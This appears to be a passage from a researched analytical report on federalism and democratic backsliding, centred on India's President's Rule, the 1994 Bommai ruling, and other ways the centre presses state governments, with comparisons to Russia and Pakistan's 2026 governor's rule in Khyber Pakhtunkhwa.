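Russia's regions started out much stronger than Venezuela's but still lost much of their autonomy. In the 1990s many Russian governors ran their regions largely as they liked, and no national party controlled them. After Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, he placed his own envoys over groups of regions, and new laws removed the governors from the upper house of parliament and made them easier to dismiss. From 2005 the president chose governors, subject to approval by regional legislatures. Landau and colleagues treat this control over regional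 leaders as a central part of Putin's consolidation of power. Direct elections returned in 2012, but the president kept the power to dismiss governors.

The Russian case seems to count against the view that strong regions outside the leader's party will restrain a national leader. One answer is that the governors were somewhat weaker than they looked. Many of their privileges came from separate bargains with a weak central government, so they had little practice in defending one another and few legal rights in common. Several also ruled their own regions as autocrats and had no particular wish to defend competitive elections. This suggests that regional independence needs secure legal foundations to restrain a national leader, and probably some commitment to democracy among regional leaders.

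### India

In India the ruling party gained ground in the states much faster than Bolsonaro did in Brazil. Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) and its allies ran eight states in 2014, according to a state-by-state list by Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak, and 21 of 29 by March 2018. Without allies, the BJP rose from five states to 15. Over the same years the Congress Party and its allies fell from 13 states to three. Kaufman and colleagues also compare the 21 states with five in 2013, which slightly exaggerates the BJP's rise because the 2013 figure appears to leave out allies.

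Besides removing opposition in the states, the BJP's state victories gradually gave it more seats in the national upper house, which can block ordinary laws. Control of 21 of 29 states also put it well above the half of state legislatures needed to ratify a change in the division of powers.

The 2018 figure was a high point, and the count has both fallen and risen since. The BJP lost three northern states that December and had regained all of them by the end of 2023. At the end of 2025, before another round of state elections in 2026, the party and its allies governed about two-thirds of India's states. There were 28 states by then, because Jammu and Kashmir had lost its statehood. Opposition parties have held some large states throughout, particularly in the south. Governing about a third of the states has been enough to sustain a serious national opposition, but not to stop the central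 government from gaining power at the states' expense.

Regional parties can also restrain the national executive when it needs their support in parliament. From the 1990s until 2014, India's national governments were coalitions that usually needed regional parties, and these parties pressed for more power for the states. The BJP won its own parliamentary majority in 2014 and 2019, which freed Modi from that pressure. It lost this majority in 2024 and has since relied on allies, including regional parties. These allies may restrain the centre more than opposition-run states can, because they can bring down the national government.

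Experts disagree about whether India belongs among the failures. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, meaning a country that holds multiparty elections but not under conditions free and fair enough to count as democratic. Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak date the change to 2019. Freedom House, however, moved India only from "free" to "partly free", and the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney thinks V-Dem's label is premature. The classification depends largely on how experts weigh pressure on journalists, activists and Muslims against elections that the ruling party still sometimes loses. The BJP's loss of its majority in 2024 seems a good reason to be cautious about the harsher label, though it doesn't show that the contest was fair. If India still counted as a democracy, only one of the four federal backsliders would have become an autocracy, and the federal rate in the table would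 fall from 50% to 25%.

### Pakistan in October 2026

In Pakistan, the centre can suspend a regional government. On 11 October 2026 the president suspended the government of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a north-western province run by the party of the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, as Shahzad and Shahid (2026) reported in *Pakistan imposes emergency rule over Imran Khan's provincial government*. The provincial governor took charge on the centre's behalf, initially for six months, and the interior ministry said it would send troops. Ministers in Islamabad accused the province of failing to fight Islamist militants. Khan's party denied this and blamed the centre for withholding money and equipment. The party had also announced a march on the capital to demand Khan's release, according to Raza (2026) in *Joint Sitting of Parliament Endorses Emergency, Governor's Rule in KP*. The national Parliament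 approved the takeover four days after it began.

By then the province's chief minister and some of his colleagues were in preventive custody, officials confirmed in Pakistan Link's *Gohar Moves PHC against Emergency, Governor's Rule in KP* (2026). The party's chairman asked the provincial high court to restore them, arguing, among other things, that the centre had needed a resolution from the provincial assembly before transferring the assembly's lawmaking powers to Parliament. The high court did not rule on his request. On orders from Pakistan's Federal Constitutional Court, it removed every challenge to direct rule from its list, along with petitions for the chief minister's release, Ali (2026) reported in *PHC strikes off petitions against governor's rule*. In mid-November the Federal Constitutional Court let the high court resume other constitutional cases, but not those on direct rule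 or preventive detention, according to Naveed (2026) in *خیبرپختونخوا گورنر راج*.

The province's elected government lost its powers in a day, and the only court that could have restored them quickly was not allowed to hear the case. Pakistan is a poor guide to established democracies, because its democratic institutions were already weaker and the militant threat was real. Hameed (2026), in *Governor's rule imposed in K-P for fourth time*, lists earlier takeovers of the province in 1975, 1994 and 1999, the last after a military coup. In 1994 the national government took over from a provincial government run by a rival party, and a different chief minister then took office.

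## India: President's Rule before and after the Bommai ruling

India's central government can also suspend an elected regional government and impose President's Rule, which it has done more than a hundred times since 1950. Until the 1990s it often used this power to remove its political opponents. The law changed in 1994, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *S.R. Bommai and Ors. v. Union of India and Ors* set conditions for President's Rule and let judges enforce them. Dismissals of opposition governments have since become much rarer, but it is unclear how much the ruling contributed, because Indian politics changed at about the same time.

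### How Article 356 works

Article 356 of the constitution covers a state whose government cannot function in accordance with the constitution. A takeover goes through these steps:

1. The Governor usually sends the President a report that constitutional government in the state has broken down. The President can also act on other information. In January 1991 the centre removed the government of Tamil Nadu even though the Governor there had refused to recommend it.
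2. The national cabinet makes the decision. Formally the President must be "satisfied" that a breakdown has occurred, but can send the cabinet's advice back for reconsideration only once.
3. The President issues a proclamation. It can transfer the state government's functions to the President and the state legislature's powers to Parliament, and it can suspend parts of the constitution that concern other state bodies.
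4. Both houses of Parliament must approve the proclamation within two months, by a simple majority. Otherwise it lapses.
5. An approved proclamation lasts six months. Parliament can renew it for six months at a time, up to three years in all.

Under Article 356(5), which the Supreme Court of India quotes in *Bommai*, Parliament can extend President's Rule beyond one year only if a national emergency is in force and the Election Commission certifies that a state election would be hard to hold. But Parliament can amend this limit. It exempted Punjab, which stayed under President's Rule from May 1987 to February 1992 during a separatist insurgency.

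The chief minister and the other ministers lose office at once. The centre can either suspend the assembly, whose members may later return and form another government, or dissolve it, which leads to a new election. Police officers and civil servants keep their jobs but take orders from the Governor, who usually runs the state with a few appointed advisers. Landau and colleagues argued that a US president would have to win over or replace large numbers of state officials. In India the centre gains control of the existing staff by replacing only the ministers.

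Article 356 also makes it riskier for a state to defy the centre. If a state fails to comply with a lawful central direction, Article 365 allows the President to treat this as a breakdown of constitutional government. A state that refuses to carry out a central law could therefore have its government dismissed, in addition to losing in court.

### From Punjab in 1951 to the mass dismissals

B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, said in 1949 that he expected such powers to remain a "dead letter". The centre first used Article 356 in June 1951, less than eighteen months after the constitution took effect. The Congress Party governed both India and Punjab at the time, and Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru suspended the Punjab assembly for almost ten months while the party's local leaders settled their quarrels.

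The centre set a more worrying precedent in Kerala in 1959. Voters there had elected a Communist government two years earlier. After a long campaign of protests against it, the centre dismissed the chief minister, E. M. S. Namboodiripad, although he still had a majority in the assembly.

The largest dismissals came in 1977 and 1980. The Janata Party, an alliance of Congress's opponents, won the national election that followed the 1975–77 Emergency. On 18 April 1977 its home minister wrote to the chief ministers of states that Congress still ran, advising them to have their assemblies dissolved. Several states sued, but the Supreme Court of India refused to intervene. On 30 April the centre dismissed nine Congress governments. It argued that voters in those states had just rejected Congress in the national election, so the state governments no longer had a mandate. Dubey, in *Fact-Check on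 the Use and Abuse of President's Rule in India*, regards this as the worst misuse of Article 356.

Indira Gandhi did the same to her opponents after returning to power, dismissing nine state governments on 17 February 1980. Congress won eight of the nine elections that followed. The exception was Tamil Nadu, where voters re-elected the chief minister she had removed.

The Janata government also avoided a vote in the upper house, where Congress still had a majority. It dissolved the nine assemblies immediately and held elections in June. All nine proclamations ended within 57 days, and new governments took office before the constitution's two-month deadline for parliamentary approval.

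### What the judges decided in 1994

On 19 April 1989 the Governor of Karnataka reported to the President that 19 legislators had withdrawn their support from S. R. Bommai, the chief minister, who belonged to the Janata Dal party. The next day seven of them wrote to the Governor again, saying that they had been misled into signing their earlier letters and still backed Bommai. The cabinet called a confidence vote for 27 April, and Bommai offered to hold it sooner. The Governor instead sent a second report without interviewing the seven, and on 21 April the Congress government in Delhi dismissed Bommai and dissolved the assembly.

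The state's High Court rejected Bommai's challenge. Nine judges of the Supreme Court heard his appeal together with challenges to five other dismissals. They ruled on 11 March 1994, almost five years after he lost office.

The ruling held that courts can review the use of Article 356. Judges may ask whether the centre had relevant material, whether that material could reasonably suggest a constitutional breakdown, and whether the centre acted in bad faith, but they may not judge whether the material was sufficient. The constitution keeps the cabinet's advice to the President secret, but not the facts behind that advice. Once a challenger makes a plausible case, the centre has to show that such facts existed. An invalid proclamation remains invalid even if Parliament approves it.

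Three other parts of the ruling have mattered most in later disputes:

- When legislators are said to have deserted a government, the Governor must normally let the assembly vote. This is the floor test. A Governor who thinks one is impossible must give written reasons. The Governor must also look for another government that could command the assembly's confidence before reporting a breakdown.
- The centre may suspend an assembly immediately but may dissolve it only after both houses of Parliament have approved the proclamation.
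- If a proclamation is invalid, a court can restore the dismissed ministers and the assembly, and it can stop a new election in the meantime. Judges have discretion over whether to do this.

The judges also said that a party's defeat in a national election, however heavy, is not a ground for dismissing its state government. That ruled out the justification used in 1977 and 1980.

Three of the six dismissals failed these tests. In Karnataka, the Governor had relied on his own opinion although a vote was only a week away. In Nagaland in 1988, the Governor had refused to let the leader of a breakaway group show that he had a majority. In Meghalaya in 1991, the Speaker, who wanted to form a government himself, had disregarded four votes that the Supreme Court had told him to allow. The centre dismissed the government anyway. All three states had since elected new assemblies, so the judges did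 not restore any of the dismissed governments. According to Frontline's *1994*, the judgment was important for its effect on later dismissals.

The judges upheld the dismissals of the BJP governments of Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Himachal Pradesh. The centre had removed them in December 1992, after a crowd destroyed a mosque at Ayodhya, in neighbouring Uttar Pradesh. The BJP had promised to build a Hindu temple on the site. None of the three governments had lost its majority. The judges held that secularism is part of the constitution's basic structure and that these governments had acted against it. Ministers had urged people to go to Ayodhya and had welcomed them back. Some ministers belonged to the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation, and would have had to enforce the ban that the centre had just imposed on it. There had been attacks on Muslims in two of the states.

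The part of the ruling on secularism is easier to abuse than the rest. A floor test counts votes, but judging whether a government endangers secularism partly requires prediction, and the judges expressly allowed the centre to act on a reasonable forecast of what might follow. A central government could stretch this argument to dismiss a state government that protects its minorities. Later central governments have been reluctant to rely on it. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Amendment to Article 356* (2005), a record of questions in the upper house, members pressed the home minister to consider dismissing the BJP government of Gujarat over anti-Muslim violence there. He would not commit himself, and the centre did not dismiss it. Gujarat's chief minister was Narendra Modi, who used his record in the state to win national office nine years later.

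### How quickly the courts acted afterwards

Judges took five years to rule in Bommai's case, and a right to restoration is of little use after such a delay. They decided three later disputes much faster, but only two ended with the old government back in office.

In Bihar, the election of February 2005 gave no party a majority. The centre imposed President's Rule on 7 March and suspended the new assembly. On 27 April the home minister, Shivraj Patil, assured the upper house that his government always kept *Bommai* in view. But he opposed writing its rules into Article 356, because suspending an assembly might give politicians time to buy its members. On 23 May his government dissolved the Bihar assembly on the grounds that members were being bought. At the time, an alliance opposed to the ruling parties in Delhi appeared close to a majority.

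Parliament had already approved the March proclamation, so the rule against early dissolution did not apply. Chief Justice Sabharwal (2006), in *Rameshwar Prasad & Ors. v. Union of India & Anr*, called the dispute "a unique case" because earlier disputes had concerned governments accused of losing their majority, whereas Bihar had no government yet. He and two colleagues found the dissolution unconstitutional. They held that suspicion that legislators were taking bribes did not entitle a Governor to stop a majority from forming. The law was still unsettled enough that lawyers for the two sides argued at length over what *Bommai* had decided (Sabharwal, Agrawal and Bhan, *Rameshwar Prasad & Ors Versus Union of India & Anr*). Two of the five judges, including Balakrishnan, disagreed with the result (*Rameshwar Prasad & Ors Versus Union of India & Anr*).

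The Supreme Court announced its decision on 7 October 2005, four and a half months after the dissolution, and gave its reasons the following January. A new election was already under way, and the judges let it continue. The alliance that the central government had kept out of office won. Its victory corrected the wrong, but voters could easily have chosen differently after eight months of central rule.

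In both disputes of 2016, Modi's government used President's Rule to remove a Congress state government after some of its legislators had rebelled. Both governments later returned to office, but the Supreme Court did not annul President's Rule in either case, contrary to what Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak write.

In Arunachal Pradesh, the Governor brought an assembly session forward by a month against the wishes of the chief minister, Nabam Tuki. At that session the rebels and the BJP voted Tuki out. The centre imposed President's Rule in late January 2016 and lifted it on 19 February, when a rebel took office with the BJP's support. On 13 July the Supreme Court quashed the Governor's order and everything the assembly had done because of it. The court restored the position of 15 December 2015, which put Tuki back in office. It did not strike down the President's Rule proclamation, which had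 ended five months earlier, although Business Standard's *What is President's rule* also describes the decision as doing so.

Tuki resigned within days because he could not win a floor test. His Congress successor briefly kept the party in power, then left it along with almost all its legislators. By the end of the year, the state had a BJP government.

The centre imposed President's Rule in Uttarakhand on 27 March 2016, the day before the chief minister, Harish Rawat, was due to face a floor test. The state's High Court struck this down on 21 April, but the Supreme Court suspended that decision the next day, so central rule resumed. The Supreme Court then ordered a floor test for 10 May, in which the nine rebels disqualified by the Speaker could not vote. Rawat won by 33 votes to 28, and the centre withdrew President's Rule. The Supreme Court had not annulled it, but had made the centre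 accept a vote.

| State | Centre's action | Court action that settled the dispute | Time taken | Did the old government return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnataka | 21 April 1989 | Supreme Court ruling, 11 March 1994 | 4 years, 11 months | No |
| Bihar | Assembly dissolved 23 May 2005 | Supreme Court order, 7 October 2005 | 4½ months | There was none to restore, and the assembly did not return |
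| Arunachal Pradesh | President's Rule from late January 2016 | Supreme Court ruling, 13 July 2016 | 5½ months | Yes, for a few days |
| Uttarakhand | President's Rule from 27 March 2016 | Court-ordered floor test, 10 May 2016 | 44 days | Yes, until the 2017 election |

The Uttarakhand case moved quickly partly because a court in the state could hear it at once, which the Peshawar High Court could not do for Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in 2026. Even so, the centre ran Uttarakhand for over six weeks. *Bommai* does not prevent the centre from suspending a state government first and defending the decision later. A national leader who needed control of a state's police for only a few weeks, for example during a disputed national election, might get what they wanted before any judge ruled.

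### How often the centre has used it

The Home Ministry counted 115 uses of President's Rule up to March 2016, which is the closest thing to an official total. It gave the figure in reply to a freedom-of-information request, on which Factly based *How many times is the President's Rule imposed so far?*. The ministry counted by calendar year, with 92 uses to the end of 1992 and two more in 1993, in Tripura and Manipur. The resulting total of 94 before the ruling is consistent with the judges' figure of more than 90.

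| Period | Uses | Uses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1971–1990 | 63 | 3.2 |
| 1991 to the ruling in March 1994 | 11 | 3.4 |
| March 1994 to March 2016 | 21 | 1.0 |
| April 2016 to early December 2026 | 3 | 0.3 |

The last row adds Jammu and Kashmir in 2018, Maharashtra in 2019 and Manipur in 2025. On these figures, the centre used President's Rule about 2.1 times a year before the ruling and 0.7 times a year after it. India also had more states in the later period, so the rate per state fell even more.

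Other published totals exceed 130. They generally include union territories, where central rule has a different legal basis, and periods of "Governor's rule" under Jammu and Kashmir's former constitution. Some also count a renewed proclamation as a new use. A few lists now wrongly include West Bengal in May 2026. The chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, refused to resign after losing an election, and the assembly's five-year term then ran out, according to NDTV's *Governor Dissolves Bengal Assembly After Mamata Banerjee Refuses To Resign* (2026). The Governor dissolved the assembly under Article 174, the ordinary power to do so, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Governor dissolves West Bengal govt after Mamata refused to resign* (2026).

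These totals also mix abuses with reasonable uses. President's Rule is hard to avoid when no party can form a government, and the centre has sometimes imposed it on its own party's state governments. The Supreme Court's remark in 1994 that almost all uses had been against opposition parties was therefore too strong. To separate abuses from reasonable uses, Dubey sorted 113 cases into routine, controversial and law-and-order uses. He treated court rulings as final, so he classed the dismissals of December 1992 as law-and-order uses. A reader who disagreed with the judges would count more abuses.

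Congress was in power nationally for 84 of the 115 uses of President's Rule, or 73%, according to Factly's *Which state was under President's rule most number of times?*. It governed for nearly 80% of the period covered, so its opponents used the power slightly more relative to their time in office.

### Did the ruling cause the fall?

The first problem with crediting the judges is that much of the fall came before 1994. Factly counts 49 uses of President's Rule between 1970 and 1980, which leaves between 14 and 17 for 1981–1990, depending on whether its figure includes 1970. The rate therefore fell from nearly five a year in the 1970s to less than two in the 1980s. Dubey likewise finds that controversial uses dropped sharply after 1980. At most, *Bommai* can explain the later, smaller fall, from about two uses a year between 1981 and the ruling to about one a year over the following 22 years.

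Coalition government is the most common rival explanation. The regional parties that national governments relied on until 2014 had good reason to oppose a power that could be used against their own state governments. This is plausible, but dependence on other parties can also push a government to use the power. Chandra Shekhar, whose minority government lasted about eight months in 1990–91, used Article 356 five times, as many times as Atal Bihari Vajpayee did in six years. Shekhar's government depended on the support of Congress, which wanted the Tamil Nadu government removed. Dubey's figures suggest more generally that short-lived, insecure governments misused the power most.

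The BJP's majority from 2014 partly tests whether coalition partners alone had restrained the centre. If they had, dismissals should have returned to roughly their old level. There were two contested removals in early 2016, and Dubey pointed out at the time that Modi's rate compared badly with those of his recent predecessors. But in the more than ten years since the courts reversed the results in Arunachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand, the centre has not used President's Rule to remove an opposition government with a majority. That is consistent with the view that judges deter dismissals, but also with the possibility that the centre found easier methods, such as encouraging legislators to defect.

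The upper house has also been an obstacle. In February 1999 Vajpayee's government dismissed the government of Bihar after a massacre of lower-caste villagers. It won the vote in the lower house but had no majority in the upper one, so it revoked the proclamation after 24 days and the dismissed government returned. No court has restored a state government that quickly. Modi's government also lacked an upper-house majority in 2016. The Rajya Sabha's *Proclamations under Article 356 of the Constitution* (2016) records a minister presenting the proclamation of 27 March to the upper house on 25 April. The opposition could probably have defeated it there, and it would then have lapsed in late May even without the courts.

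The upper house also had a hostile majority in 1977, yet nine state governments fell because the Janata government could dissolve the assemblies and finish the elections before a vote was due. *Bommai* prevents this by forbidding dissolution until both houses approve President's Rule. The ruling and the upper house therefore depend on each other to some extent. The ruling stops a government from avoiding the upper house, but if that house were certain to approve, the ruling would delay dissolution only by the few days needed to hold two votes.

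The ruling also gave other officials a reason to object. President K. R. Narayanan sent back proposals for President's Rule in Uttar Pradesh in 1997 and in Bihar in 1998. The cabinet dropped the first proposal and shelved the second for a few months. A president could have sent back such proposals before the 1994 ruling, but would have had less law to cite.

After the 1994 ruling, Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao did not dismiss any state government that clearly had a majority, but the centre still imposed President's Rule under Article 356 while he was in office. It did so in Bihar in March 1995, for a week, to cover a delayed election, and in Uttar Pradesh that October, after a coalition collapsed. These cases contradict Dubey's statement that Rao never used Article 356 again after the ruling, so some of the evidence usually offered for the ruling's effect is weaker than it looks.

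*Bommai* probably did not cause most of the drop in the use of President's Rule from its 1970s peak, but it is a large part of why the mass dismissals have not returned. The upper house is the part of this protection most likely to weaken, because a party that keeps winning states eventually gains control of it. The BJP and its allies passed the halfway mark there in 2024, and since then the courts have had to provide more of the restraint by themselves. Two years is too short to tell whether they can.

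### Manipur and the 2026 change to the Inter-State Council

The central government most recently imposed President's Rule in Manipur, a north-eastern state governed by its own party, the BJP. Ethnic violence broke out there on 3 May 2023 and displaced about 60,000 people. Opposition parties argued that constitutional government in the state had broken down, but the centre left the BJP chief minister, N. Biren Singh, in office for another 21 months. It imposed President's Rule on 13 February 2025, after Singh had resigned and the party could not agree on a successor.

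In Uttarakhand, by contrast, the same central government had imposed President's Rule one day before a vote that would have shown whether the Congress chief minister still had a majority. *Bommai* lets judges review a decision to impose President's Rule, but it offers little help when the centre tolerates a serious breakdown under an ally.

In other respects the centre followed the rules in Manipur. It suspended the assembly without dissolving it, Parliament approved and renewed the proclamation, and central rule ended after 355 days, about ten days before the one-year limit. After that, only a national emergency could have justified another renewal. The limit probably hastened the return of elected government. A new BJP chief minister, Yumnam Khemchand Singh, took office with the support of the same assembly on 4 February 2026, the date he gives in IANS's *Manipur govt working to facilitate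 return of violence-hit people* (2026).

Direct rule did not resolve the crisis. Around 24,000 people were still in relief camps in September, according to IANS's *Manipur to complete rehabilitation of violence-hit people after law and order improves* (2026). The deputy chief minister, Nemcha Kipgen, a member of the Kuki minority, did not attend a cabinet meeting in person in the state capital until December 2026, according to The Sentinel's *Nemcha Kipgen Returns to Imphal After Over 3 Years* (2026).

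In September 2026 the centre also changed who speaks for a state in the Inter-State Council during President's Rule. Under an amended order, the council must now invite the state's Governor, and similar provision applies to Delhi, Puducherry, and Jammu and Kashmir, according to webindia123's *President Murmu amends Inter-State Council Order to include Governors, LGs* (2026). The council brings chief ministers together with the prime minister and senior national ministers. It has debated limits on Article 356 itself, including the recommendations of the Sarkaria Commission, a 1980s inquiry into relations between the centre and the states that wanted the power used only sparingly.

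The amendment will probably have little practical effect, since the council seldom meets and the amendment replaces an earlier provision rather than creating a new power. But the centre appoints the Governor, so a state under President's Rule has no elected representative of its own government in the one constitutional forum where all the states can object together.

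## India: how the centre presses state governments without dismissing them

Since 2016, India's central government has not used President's Rule to remove an opposition government with a majority, but it has other ways to weaken or replace one. Critics of the Modi government often argue that *Bommai* only moved central pressure onto these other tools, but this is at most partly right.

Most of these tools are older than the ruling. In 1957 the Governor of Kerala sent the Communist government's education bill to the President instead of approving it. Defections brought down so many state governments after 1967 that Parliament passed a law against them in 1985. The centre's powers over state borrowing and boundaries date from the original constitution. The money-laundering law that central agencies have used against chief ministers is newer, but Parliament passed it in 2002 for reasons unrelated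 to the ruling.

The timing doesn't fit well either. If *Bommai* had led the centre to switch to these tools, they should have become prominent in the mid-1990s, but the best-known cases date from after 2014, when the BJP no longer depended on regional partners. More plausibly, *Bommai* only made dismissal harder, so when a central government strong enough to press the states returned, it had reason to choose other methods. Governments opposed to the BJP fell in Karnataka in 2019, Madhya Pradesh in 2020 and Maharashtra in 2022. Each time the BJP or its allies took office within days, without President's Rule.

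### Governors who hold up state laws

A state bill becomes law only with the assent of the Governor or the President. Under Article 200 the Governor can approve a bill, return it to the assembly with comments, or reserve it for the President, which in practice leaves the decision to the central cabinet. If the assembly passes a returned bill again, the Governor may not withhold assent. The Governor should return a bill "as soon as possible", but the article sets no deadline, so a Governor can block a bill by doing nothing.

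Tamil Nadu's assembly passed 12 bills between January 2020 and April 2023, according to the chronology in *State of T.N. v Governor of T.N.* (2026). R. N. Ravi became Governor in September 2021 and took no action on them until October 2023. After the state sued, he refused assent to ten. The assembly passed those ten again, and he reserved them for the President. Most of them reduced the Governor's role in running state universities.

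On 8 April 2025 two Supreme Court judges found this illegal and declared that the ten bills had received assent, as Supreme Court Observer's *Pendency of bills before Tamil Nadu Governor* explains. According to Deccan Herald, they also gave Governors one month to withhold assent to a bill or reserve it on the state ministers' advice, three months to do so against that advice, and one month to approve a bill that the assembly had passed again. Kerala asked to withdraw a similar case because it thought the ruling had settled the law, I-CONnect reported.

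The deadlines lasted seven months. In May the President put 14 questions about the ruling to the Supreme Court, and five judges answered them on 20 November. Their opinion, *In Re* (2025), advised that courts cannot set deadlines for Governors or the President, treat a bill as approved, or review a Governor's choice among the three options. State ministers' advice does not bind the Governor in that choice. If a Governor's inaction is "prolonged, unexplained, and indefinite", a court can order a decision within a reasonable time, but cannot say what the decision should be.

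The centre's case rested mainly on the text of the Constitution, which sets no deadlines for assent. In her questions, the President also described assent as involving the uniformity of laws and national security, which a state assembly may not weigh properly. *Constitutional Silence or Judicial Activism*, published by Law and Other Things, similarly argues that deadlines and automatic assent need a constitutional amendment. Opposition-run states replied that the centre was using the President's questions to appeal against a ruling it had lost.

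Verfassungsblog's *A De Facto Union Veto* (2025) argues that the opinion in effect lets the centre veto state laws. This seems right for bills that a Governor reserves, because the constitution does not require the President to approve a bill that the assembly has passed again. The judges noted this but did not discuss it further, because nobody had asked them about it. The criticism is less fair for bills that a Governor ignores, since a court can still end the delay. But each state now has to sue and show that its own wait has been too long.

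Tamil Nadu's win in April 2025 brought it little immediate benefit. The Madras High Court suspended the ten laws in May, and the state was still trying to bring them into force when the advisory opinion came out, according to NDTV's *What Changes For Tamil Nadu After Top Court's Note On Governors, Bills*.

Since then, much has depended on who holds each office. In September 2026 a different Governor of Tamil Nadu approved 12 bills from the first assembly session of a newly elected government, the Tamil-language newspaper Dinamani reported. That month the Supreme Court also closed a case that Punjab had brought against its Governor for reserving two bills (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Closes Punjab's Plea Against Governor Reserving Two Bills*). In Chhattisgarh, a Governor left several bills undecided under a Congress government that lost office in 2023. The BJP government that replaced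 it now wants to drop the lawsuit over those bills, though a co-petitioner objects (Kaiser, 2026, *Chhattisgarh govt seeks to withdraw Governor veto plea*). A Governor who delays until the state government changes may therefore never have to justify the delay.

The centre chooses Governors with few legal constraints. Four new Governors took office or were about to do so in October 2026, including a former national general secretary of the BJP, according to Hindustan Times' *Four new faces appointed governors, two get transfers* (2026). The Sarkaria Commission had advised against sending politicians from the national ruling party to states run by its opponents. Congress governments also appointed loyalists. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the centre may not remove a Governor merely for disagreeing with it, but this gives little protection to a state whose Governor agrees with the centre.

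### Arresting a chief minister

The Enforcement Directorate (ED), an agency under the national finance ministry, can investigate money laundering without a state's permission. The money-laundering law makes bail unusually hard to get. If the prosecutor objects, a judge can normally grant bail only after finding reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect is not guilty. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld this rule and the ED's powers of arrest.

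The ED arrested Hemant Soren in a case about land on 31 January 2024, just after he resigned as chief minister of Jharkhand, and a party colleague replaced him. Soren spent almost five months in jail before the state's High Court granted him bail, finding reason to believe he was not guilty. He returned to office within a week.

Arvind Kejriwal, who led the elected government of Delhi, refused to resign when the ED arrested him on 21 March 2024 over the city's alcohol licensing policy. The Supreme Court released him for three weeks in May so that he could campaign in the national election. In July it granted him bail in the ED's case, but a second central agency had by then arrested him on related charges. He left jail on 13 September under conditions that barred him from his office, and resigned a few days later. His party lost the Delhi election the following February.

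The government says that the agencies follow the evidence and that high office should not protect anyone. Judges have sometimes agreed, as when Delhi's High Court upheld Kejriwal's arrest. His party and its allies said the purpose was to sideline an opponent during an election. The cases show that an agency answering to the centre can keep a state's leader from daily work for months without proving anything at trial, though they don't show that the charges were invented.

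In August 2025, Home Minister Amit Shah introduced the 130th Amendment Bill, a constitutional amendment that would remove a prime minister, chief minister or other minister from office on the 31st consecutive day in custody on serious charges. Its stated aim is to stop politicians from running governments from jail, according to The Pioneer's *Panel reworks Bill to remove Chief Ministers* (2026). Prabhasakshi's *Kejriwal जैसा उदाहरण दोबारा ना बने* (2026) presents the bill as a way to prevent another case like Kejriwal's. Opposition parties call the bill a tool for destabilising their state governments, and most of them boycotted the parliamentary committee examining it.

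That committee's draft report proposed suspending ministers instead of removing them, with the suspension ending automatically if a court acquits the minister or the prosecution stalls. Members postponed the draft in July 2026 while they were voting on it. Some BJP members had opposed parts of it (The Pioneer, 2026, *CM removal Bill hits a pause*). The report is now due in the last week of Parliament's winter session (Mishra, 2026, *JPC examining bill to remove PM, CMs gets extension*). Congress says that the BJP lacks the two-thirds majority it needs to pass the amendment (Ranjan, 2026, *Congress says it will fight proposed constitutional amendment on removal of CMs*).

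Suspension would be fairer to a minister who turns out to be innocent, but the effect on a state government would be almost the same. Under either version, Kejriwal would have lost his powers on 20 April 2024, three weeks before any court released him. The bill also covers the prime minister, but the central agencies answer to the prime minister's own government, so the prime minister faces much less risk than the states' ministers do.

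### Grants and borrowing limits

Indian states do about 60% of the country's public spending but raise only about 40% of its revenue. This dependence is one reason why *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* rates their financial institutions as weak relative to the centre. It is hard for the centre to threaten to withhold a state's share of national taxes, because an independent Finance Commission recommends how to share them and the centre normally follows its formula. The centre has more discretion over grants for particular programmes and over borrowing, because Article 293 requires a state that owes it money to get its consent before borrowing more.

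In March 2022 the centre stopped paying West Bengal under the national rural jobs programme, saying that inspectors had found fraud and that the law allowed this. The state government, run by a party that had beaten the BJP in an election ten months earlier, said that the centre was punishing the state's voters, though both explanations could be true. In June 2025 the Calcutta High Court ordered the programme to resume, reasoning that the centre could investigate fraud and impose conditions but could not suspend the whole scheme indefinitely. The Supreme Court rejected the centre's appeal that October, more than three and a half years after the payments stopped. Two months later Parliament passed a law replacing the programme with one that requires most states to pay 40% of the cost.

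Kerala did worse in a dispute over borrowing. It sued in December 2023 because the centre had counted the debts of state-owned bodies against the state's borrowing limit. The centre argued that hidden state debts could harm the whole country's credit and that Kerala had already borrowed too much. In April 2024 the Supreme Court refused to raise the limit while the case continued, and referred the constitutional questions to five judges, who do not appear to have decided them. The centre's economic argument is serious, but the same power lets it put financial pressure on a state government run by its opponents. A judge would need to go through years of accounts to tell whether the centre was protecting the country's credit or punishing an opponent.

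### Bringing down a government through defections

The anti-defection law, in the constitution's Tenth Schedule, takes away the seat of a legislator who leaves their party or votes against its instructions. It has two large gaps. The assembly's Speaker, who usually belongs to the ruling party, decides each case. Legislators can also resign, which lowers the number needed for a majority, and then stand for election again with another party.

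Karnataka's governing coalition fell in July 2019, when it lost a confidence vote by 99 to 105 after more than a dozen of its legislators had resigned or stayed away. The Supreme Court later upheld the Speaker's decision to disqualify the rebels but let them run in the by-elections. The BJP, now in government, won 12 of the 15 seats contested.

In Maharashtra in June 2022, Eknath Shinde led about 40 of the 55 Shiv Sena legislators in a revolt against their party's chief minister, Uddhav Thackeray. The Governor ordered a confidence vote, the Supreme Court refused to delay it, and Thackeray resigned the night before it was due. Shinde took office with the BJP's support. Eleven months later, five Supreme Court judges found that the Governor had lacked good grounds for ordering the vote. They could not restore Thackeray, because he had resigned without facing it. The Speaker's post had by then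 passed to a BJP member, who refused to disqualify Shinde's group.

Shinde's supporters said that Thackeray had betrayed voters first, by fighting the 2019 election alongside the BJP and then governing with its rivals. Thackeray's side said that the rebels had yielded to money and the threat of central investigations. A court can seldom establish why a legislator changed sides. *Bommai* does not solve this problem, since the floor test it requires protects a government only while its members stay loyal.

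Parties other than the centre's also gain from defections. In Telangana, ten legislators from a regional party moved to Congress, the state's ruling party. In July 2025 the Supreme Court gave the Speaker three months to rule on their disqualification and urged Parliament to reconsider whether Speakers should decide such cases. The judgment makes it harder for Speakers to delay, but legislators can still switch parties by resigning their seats.

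### Abolishing a state

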